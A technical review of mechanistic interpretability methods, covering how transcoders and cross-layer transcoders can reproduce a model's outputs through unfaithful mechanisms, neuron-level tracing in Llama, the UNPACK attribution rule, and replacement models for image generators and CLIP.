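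*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this in a model whose true features are known. A transcoder fitted the MLP's outputs closely, with a normalized squared error of 0.01, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. An autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Imitating the MLP's computation therefore seems to produce better features than reconstructing its output, but even a 1% error didn't mean that the transcoder had found the right ones.

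*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this point, comparing a replacement model to a laboratory animal that biologists study in place of another species. An explanation of the replacement applies to the original only if the two work alike, and matching outputs don't establish this because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The criticism applies to the token-matching test and the exact match on one prompt. Perturbation experiments are a stricter test because they compare internal activations under conditions where different mechanisms may respond differently.

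### A transcoder that memorizes a repeated example

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small model in which a transcoder demonstrably finds the wrong mechanism. The model takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each output depends only on the input in the same place, and two neurons per place are enough to compute it. Most training inputs were random, with each number either zero or between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs with a tanh sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the right features, one for positive and one for negative values in each place.

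Olah then made one particular input appear again and again:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder gained a new feature that contributes

p × ReLU(k(p · x) − b)

where k and b are constants. For illustration, let k be 1 and b be 2. On the repeated input, p · x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes p, which is the right answer. On (1, 1, 0, …), p · x is 2 and the feature is inactive. The feature has memorized one example, although the absolute-value model treats that example like any other.

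The sparsity penalty favors memorization because memorizing p takes only one active feature, while the correct features need three, one for each 1. Memorization requires both an input that recurs in the transcoder's training data and pressure to use few features. When Olah varied the two, the amount of memorization depended on their product. The features for the first three places also shifted so that they stayed inactive on p.

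An attribution graph for p would be wrong even though the transcoder's output is right. In the real model, the first output is 1 because the first input is 1, and the other inputs have no effect on it. In the transcoder, the first output comes from a feature that receives equal contributions from the first three inputs. If the first input rises by 0.1, the real model raises only the first output, but the memorized feature raises all three outputs by 0.1.

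This suggests checking slopes as well as values. The slopes of every output with respect to every input form a matrix called the Jacobian. At p, the first three rows and columns of the two Jacobians are

Real model: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Memorized feature: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Olah added a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between the Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

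Calculating both matrices in full would take a lot of compute for a large model. Instead, training can multiply each matrix by the same random vector v and compare the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. Training this way removed the memorized feature in the toy model, although the features for the first three places remained slightly inaccurate.

Olah presents the work as an informal note with low confidence, and mentions two complications. Training might satisfy the new term by creating features with large weights that are barely active, which changes the slopes while barely reducing sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a real model spreads each feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. A good transcoder should leave out those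 nine.

The Jacobians match poorly in large models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the real MLP in Gemma 3 4B. "Neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions closely match those of a single MLP neuron, reached the same 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features together reached about 0.05. Some mismatch is harmless under the superposition argument, but that argument doesn't seem to cover features that contribute almost nothing to the match.

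They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a pair with a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one transcoder had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. Either transcoder would match the model exactly once error nodes were added. Two largely different sets of features can't both be the units the model uses, although they might be two ways of splitting up the same steps.

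Making transcoders larger may not help. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report that on 18L the Jacobian match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. One built-in limit is that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes along at most 50 directions, however many features it has in total. They got a better match by replacing each MLP with a sparse set of matrices, each of which can respond along many directions.

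### Two steps that become one

Olah suggests that layer-by-layer training limits how much a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's. Two programs can produce the same sorted list using different algorithms, but if their memory contents match after every step, they are probably running the same algorithm. Similarly, a transcoder has to match the output of every MLP and has only one nonlinear step to do it.

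This argument is weaker for CLTs. A feature that reads at layer 1 can write to every later layer, so a CLT can match each intermediate result without using one to compute the next. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, shows this in a model that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the researchers set the weights by hand, so they know the correct mechanism. The first MLP has four neurons:

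m₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1)
m₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)
m₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1)
m₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then m₁ = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If a and b are equal, m₁ and m₂ are both zero. The second MLP combines the results:

y = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ − 1)

When both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and y is 1, but when only one is true, the sum is 1 and y is 0. The second MLP therefore depends on the first one's output.

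The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it replaced the two-step computation with a lookup table, reconstructing both MLPs perfectly without ever activating a feature at the second layer. It used only eight features, all at the first layer. Four of them each activated for one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer together. The other four handled cases where an XOR is false.

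For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the real model computes m₁ = 1 and m₃ = 1, then uses them to compute y = 1. An attribution graph based on the CLT has edges from the inputs to a first-layer feature and from that feature to y, but none from m₁ or m₃ to y. Deleting m₁ from the residual stream between the MLPs lowers y to 0 in the real model, but y stays at 1 in the local replacement model because the first-layer feature, which is computed before the deletion, writes directly to y.

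The problem would not show up in any of the usual scores. The reconstruction error is zero, so there are no errors to add, and the replacement and completeness scores are both 1. Even the uncorrected replacement model gives the right answer on every input.

PLTs trained on the same model learned the correct second step. A PLT feature could instead have computed y directly from a, b, c and d, which are still in the residual stream when the second layer reads it. But a PLT needs an active feature at the second layer to write y either way, so skipping the intermediate results would not reduce the number of active features.

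For a CLT it does save something, because the sparsity penalty uses the length of a feature's output vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 3 to one layer and a vector of length 4 to the next, the joined vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, not 7. The tanh then flattens the difference further. If the feature's activation times the constant c is 1, the penalties are

Writing to the first layer only: λ tanh(3) ≈ 0.995λ
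Writing to both layers: λ tanh(5) ≈ 1.000λ
Using a separate feature for each layer: λ(tanh(3) + tanh(4)) ≈ 1.994λ

An extra output vector adds about 0.005λ to the penalty, while an extra feature adds almost λ. The same difference lets a CLT merge seven copies of a Copenhagen feature into one, and it applies equally when the later layer does something new with the information.

The researchers suggest cutting the connection between the layers to distinguish the two cases. If both layers only add to the same feature, most of the feature should remain. If the later layer needs the earlier layer's result, as in the Boolean model, the behaviour breaks.

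The Boolean model has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually easy to build. A language model has far too many possible inputs for a CLT to store them all, so the CLT may have to represent more of the intermediate steps. The example proves that a wrong mechanism can score better on the training objective than the right one, but not that it usually does.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

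Ameisen and colleagues had already found a possible case in 18L. In the PLT graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph merges the Copenhagen features at layer 1 and does not show this chain. If 18L works this way, the CLT is unfaithful. But the PLTs may have introduced the pattern, and nobody knows the true mechanism.

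A broader test of the theory, beyond the Boolean model, used a CLT and a set of PLTs trained on GPT-2 Small, with about 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. The theory predicts this difference, but the difference would also appear if the CLT were correctly merging features that several layers repeat.

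Across several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the features' contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs, whereas it built up steadily with depth in the PLT graphs. The CLT and the PLTs came from different groups and were trained differently, which could explain part of the difference.

Their most detailed case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B has to continue "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The PLT graph contains features for forms of the word "sell" and separate features for present-tense verbs in a list. Together these promote "sell", which suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memory of the licence. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its features for "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify individual tokens, which suggests pure memorization.

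To check that the verb features were general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the list prompts and none of the control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The underlying model therefore responds to these directions as expected, which makes the PLT account more plausible. But a model can respond to a direction without relying on it for this particular prediction, so the CLT account could still be right.

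Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combines the effects of neurons in several layers shouldn't look much like any one of them, so faithful connections could also produce this correlation.

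The most direct remedy would be to penalise the output vectors separately, so that writing to two layers is penalised about as much as using two features. The work on the Boolean model did not include a test of this. In one experiment on Qwen 3, a similar change made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390, and training the CLT would take much less compute, but a feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

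### How much does unfaithfulness matter?

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee faithfulness, but they hope two parts of their training limit the problem. First, they train on broad data, so a transcoder that has learned the wrong function is more likely to produce errors that training can correct. In the example with inputs of 1 and 2, adding an input of 3 to the training data would have revealed the transcoder's mistake. Second, they train the transcoders to match every MLP's output instead of only the model's final answer.

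Training on more data of the same kind would not have fixed the transcoder in either toy model. Olah's transcoder was trained on many random inputs and still memorized the repeated one, because doing so used fewer features. The Boolean CLT was trained on every possible input and already matched both layers perfectly.

A further reply is that a graph only needs to provide a hypothesis about the mechanism, which experiments on the underlying model can then test. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku includes an intermediate step for Texas. When researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the original model produced this changed answer, even though the features came from the transcoder.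 The result is good evidence for the Texas step because the change had to pass through the model's own later layers.

This works best for steps that the graph includes. The Boolean model's intermediate results have no effect in the CLT graph, so no one would think to test them based on that graph. An experiment on the features the graph does show would also appear to succeed, because changing what they write to both layers changes the final answer. Comparing CLT and PLT graphs for the same prompt is one way to find steps that may be missing.

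One critic of the Boolean result argued that an unfaithful mechanism matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The CLT gave the right answer on all 16 inputs, so the critic suggested testing it and the PLTs on values other than 1 and −1, to see whether the CLT diverged from the real model and whether the PLTs did better.

Lange, one of the researchers, thought the test was worthwhile but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs could correctly multiply any pair of numbers but work differently, with one using repeated addition and the other using long multiplication.

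The critic's standard is reasonable if the goal is only to predict a model's answers. It is too weak for finding out whether the model computes an intermediate result, or for removing one, because two programs that always give the same answer can behave very differently when part of their computation is deleted. In the licence example, either standard can be applied by testing the model on an invented licence. A model that has only memorized the text should continue the invented licence differently from one that also uses general grammar, and Gemma's response favours the PLT account.

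## Does the construction work with other components and other kinds of model?

Transcoders can reach the right outputs by the wrong steps, so one alternative is to keep the model's own MLPs and trace through their neurons. This works and also removes the error nodes. Researchers have also applied the construction to image generators and tried cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in image classifiers. Comparing these versions shows which parts any such method needs and which are needed only because transcoders are imperfect.

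### Tracing through the model's own neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They change only the backward pass, where they treat the attention weights, the normalization denominators and one multiplier per neuron as constants.

The multiplier comes from Llama's activation function, SiLU, which multiplies its input g by a number σ(g) between 0 and 1. If g is 2, σ(g) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding the 0.88 constant makes the output linear in g, so two sources that each contributed 1 to g are each credited with 0.88. These credits add up to the output, but removing one source would lower the output by 1.03, to SiLU(1) = 0.73. Freezing a normalization denominator has the same drawback.

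Llama's neurons need one more adjustment because each has two inputs read from the residual stream. The neuron applies SiLU to one input and multiplies the result by the other. If SiLU outputs 1.76 and the other input is 3, the neuron's activation is about 5.3. Gradient-based attribution assigns the full 5.3 to each input, for a total of 10.6, so the method halves the gradient at the multiplication. A transcoder feature has only one such input and doesn't need this step.

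The neurons reproduce the MLP's output exactly, so there is no error term. Suppose the layer-1 MLP in the two-position example again computes 3 × ReLU(x − 1). Its neuron writes the full 3 at position 1, where the transcoder wrote 2.8 and left an error of 0.2. If the embedding there drops from 2 to 1, the neuron switches off and the residual stream correctly becomes 1, whereas the version with feature f gave 1.2.

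Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs needed about as many features.

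Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they wrongly treated the entries of the MLP's output vector, after the second matrix, as neurons. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a role that single entries of the output don't have. Replacing integrated gradients with the linearized backward pass closed the rest of the gap. Integrated gradients averages slopes at several points between two inputs, and took ten backward passes instead of one.

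For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups Anthropic had found with a CLT in a different model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the top answer. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

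Reading through 257 neurons for one question would be tedious. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups neurons that respond to the same prompt tokens and affect the same outputs. Language models then describe each group. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

Another experiment used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although incoherent answers also rose from 5% to 21%. Because there are no transcoders to train, tracing 10,000 arithmetic prompts took only about six hours on four GPUs. The same pipeline also ran on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

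### Why dropping weak neurons brings the error back

Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoders beat neurons on interpretability and graph quality, which seems to conflict with these results. But their neuron baseline set weakly active neurons to zero, so it no longer reproduced the MLP exactly.

Suppose two strong neurons write 2.0 and 0.8, and twenty weak ones write 0.01 each, so the MLP's output is 3.0. Without the weak neurons the output is 2.8, and an exact match needs an error term of 0.2, as it did with the transcoder. SiLU almost never outputs exactly zero, so a threshold on Llama's neurons would always drop some nonzero contributions. A threshold on activation can also drop a neuron that matters, because a weakly active neuron may have a long output vector.

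Arora and colleagues point out that the 2025 work didn't report the simplest comparison, which keeps every neuron. Their own method also drops neurons, but only after the tracing. For the Dallas question, it kept neurons whose effect was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the top five tokens. A researcher can put any dropped neuron back in the graph and trace its inputs, which isn't possible with an error node. But when Arora and colleagues tested their circuits, they held the missing neurons at their averages, so a constant again replaced whatever the circuit left out.

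The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because they measure different things. The 2026 work shows that a small number of neurons can account for simple behaviours. It compares neurons with autoencoders, not transcoders, and doesn't measure whether a typical neuron is as easy to label as a typical feature. The six groups include only 23 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit, which suggests that many neurons are not as easy to label as a typical feature.

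For now, neuron tracing may be most useful for narrowing down candidates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses it this way on the open Pythia models, scoring neurons on 400 examples and then testing the highest-scoring ones causally. Letting gradients pass through the other MLPs, instead of stopping them there, made little difference to the results. The paper also uses integrated gradients to check separately whether the linearization had biased the ranking.

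### One rule for attention and MLPs

Neuron tracing still takes the attention patterns as given. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, describe a method called UNPACK that also follows credit into the attention scores. It starts from the fact that attention layers and MLPs can both be written as

φ(S)U

where S is a set of scores, φ turns them into weights, and U holds the values to be added up. In attention, φ is the softmax and the values are the vectors that the OV circuit moves. In an MLP, the scores are the neurons' summed inputs, φ is the activation function and the values are the neurons' output vectors.

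UNPACK works backwards from a logit. It divides a component's contribution among the values that the component selected, using the weights from the forward pass. It then divides each value's share among the earlier components that contributed to its score, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. The more precise form of its rule for neurons holds the ratio φ(S)/S constant. For SiLU, this ratio is σ(S), the same multiplier that Arora and colleagues hold fixed.

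The rule for attention is more arbitrary. The best-performing version gives the query, the key and the value a third of the credit each, but nothing in the model requires an equal split.

UNPACK also loses credit when contributions nearly cancel. If two sources contribute 3 and −2, dividing by their sum of 1 gives them shares of 300% and −200%, and such shares grow rapidly over many layers. UNPACK therefore divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which here is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The shares become 75% and −50%, which total only 25%, so three quarters of the credit is lost. In a local replacement model, by contrast, the effects on a feature always add up to its preactivation, apart from biases.

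Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Earlier research had found a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 Small. In this circuit, the second "Bob" triggers heads that suppress "Bob" as the next word.

The best version of UNPACK gave the most credit to the "Alice" token on 97 of 100 prompts. Versions that followed only the keys did so on at most 58, even when the comparison left out the start-of-text marker. This is weak evidence for the method, because the copied token would also get credit in a model that simply copies a name.

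A better test traces the score for "Bob" relative to "Alice" and compares the two places where "Bob" appears. The first "Bob" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second received 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the later position received 23.9% of the credit for its own score. UNPACK therefore detected the suppression at the right token. It also recovered three known connections between groups of heads in at least 95% of cases, although the researchers had to know whether to look at queries, keys or values.

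They also checked the scores for single steps in five Pythia models by removing one component at a time from the input to later layers. Within a layer, the scores ranked components well by how much their removal damaged the model's predictions, with average correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 for effects through MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for effects through attention. This supports the scores for individual steps but not the full chain of credit, which they tested only on the name task.

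### Image generators

FLUX.1[schnell] turns noise into an image step by step, so *DifFRACT* builds a separate local replacement model for each step. The network uses 512 vectors for the text and 1,024 for patches of the image. The two streams have separate MLPs but share their attention layers, so the frozen patterns also fix how much each image patch attends to each word.

At each step, the network also rescales and shifts its vectors by amounts that depend on the step and the prompt. These amounts are constant for a fixed step and prompt, so they add no nonlinearity. However, the transcoders must be given the step. Without it, the text transcoder at one layer had about twice the error, and the one at another layer needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features.

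The rest of the method carries over, with two refinements described earlier. The model recomputes the average that normalization subtracts, and a small correction compensates for rounding in attention. The next table compares the results for three image generators. The first three rows of results give the average cosine similarity between the replacement model's final image representation and the original model's.

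| | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per image | 4 | 50 | 40 |
| Transcoders at every step, no error terms | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.922 |
| Local replacement model at the first step | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.960 |
| Local replacement model at a late step | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| Median rank correlation with removal experiments | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The last row compares each graph's estimates with what happened when the researchers removed features from the original model. The targets were image features in all three models, but not the same ones, so small differences mean little.

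SD3.5-medium has the best uncorrected replacement model but the lowest correlation with the removal experiments. Its image transcoders use 867 to 2,986 active features per position, compared with 82 to 605 for FLUX.1[schnell], and the larger number probably helps them match the MLPs' outputs. As with language models, matching the outputs closely didn't guarantee a better account of the mechanism.

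A graph for FLUX explains why one feature was active, but not why the image looks as it does, because 41 later blocks have no transcoders. The explanation is much more complete for text features than for image features. Excluding constants, other features supply 84% of a text feature's preactivation in the pruned graphs, and error nodes supply 3.5%. For image features, the figures are 46% and 30%. These error nodes also include features that the software left untraced when it reached its limit.

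Building a separate model for each step matters because the text has less influence in later steps. For image features, the text supplies 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

The researchers also tested whether a graph helps to choose which features to change. FLUX often draws a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. Across eight such prompts, suppressing the "red" feature and three others chosen from its graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Suppressing "red" and the three features most often active alongside it did so in 76.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. But using the graph ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images instead of 21.7%.

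### Vision transformers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text (*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, 2026). CLIP cuts an image into patches, treats them as tokens, and adds a [CLS] token that collects information about the whole image.

In most settings, the CLTs left 5% to 11% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, less than the 20% to 30% that Draye and colleagues reported for GPT-2 and Llama. In the version with larger patches, the middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. Chatzoudis and colleagues suspect that larger patches are harder because each token holds more information.

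They then replaced the MLPs without correcting any errors. Classification accuracy stayed about as high, and sometimes improved, when they replaced only the later layers or only the [CLS] token's MLP outputs at all layers. They don't claim the same when the CLT replaces every layer for every token, where errors affect the most tokens and can build up over the most layers.

These experiments test the CLT as a stand-in but not the local replacement model, since they use neither frozen attention nor error terms. The study's measure of each layer's contribution doesn't need them. It takes the vector that one layer's features write to a later MLP output, finds its component along the full reconstructed output, and divides that by the output's length. The decoders are already linear, so the fractions for all the source layers add up to one.

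Each layer's output came mostly from features at that same layer for image patches, but from many earlier layers for the [CLS] token. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 source layers recovered the original accuracy. The [CLS] result could mean that the model gathers information gradually, but a CLT that skips intermediate steps would produce the same pattern.

### The parts that every version needs

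| | Attention weights and denominators | Units that replace or represent the MLP | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original construction | fixed | transcoder features | yes |
| Neuron tracing | fixed | all neurons | no |
| Neurons above a threshold | fixed | strongly active neurons | yes |
| UNPACK | fixed, with attention scores traced separately | all neurons | no |
| Image generators | fixed | transcoder features | yes, plus a rounding correction |
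| CLTs in CLIP | live | transcoder features | no, errors stay uncorrected |

Every method here that computes attributions through several layers fixes the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from one run. The CLIP study can let them vary because its scores never pass through attention or normalization.

The methods also handle the nonlinearity inside the MLP differently. Transcoder graphs stop at each feature's preactivation, while the neuron methods replace the activation function with a fixed multiplier.

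Error nodes are necessary only when the chosen units don't add up to the MLP's output, either because a transcoder is inaccurate or because someone has dropped some neurons. A perfect transcoder would need no error nodes, but its graphs would still depend on the attention patterns and denominators of a single prompt.
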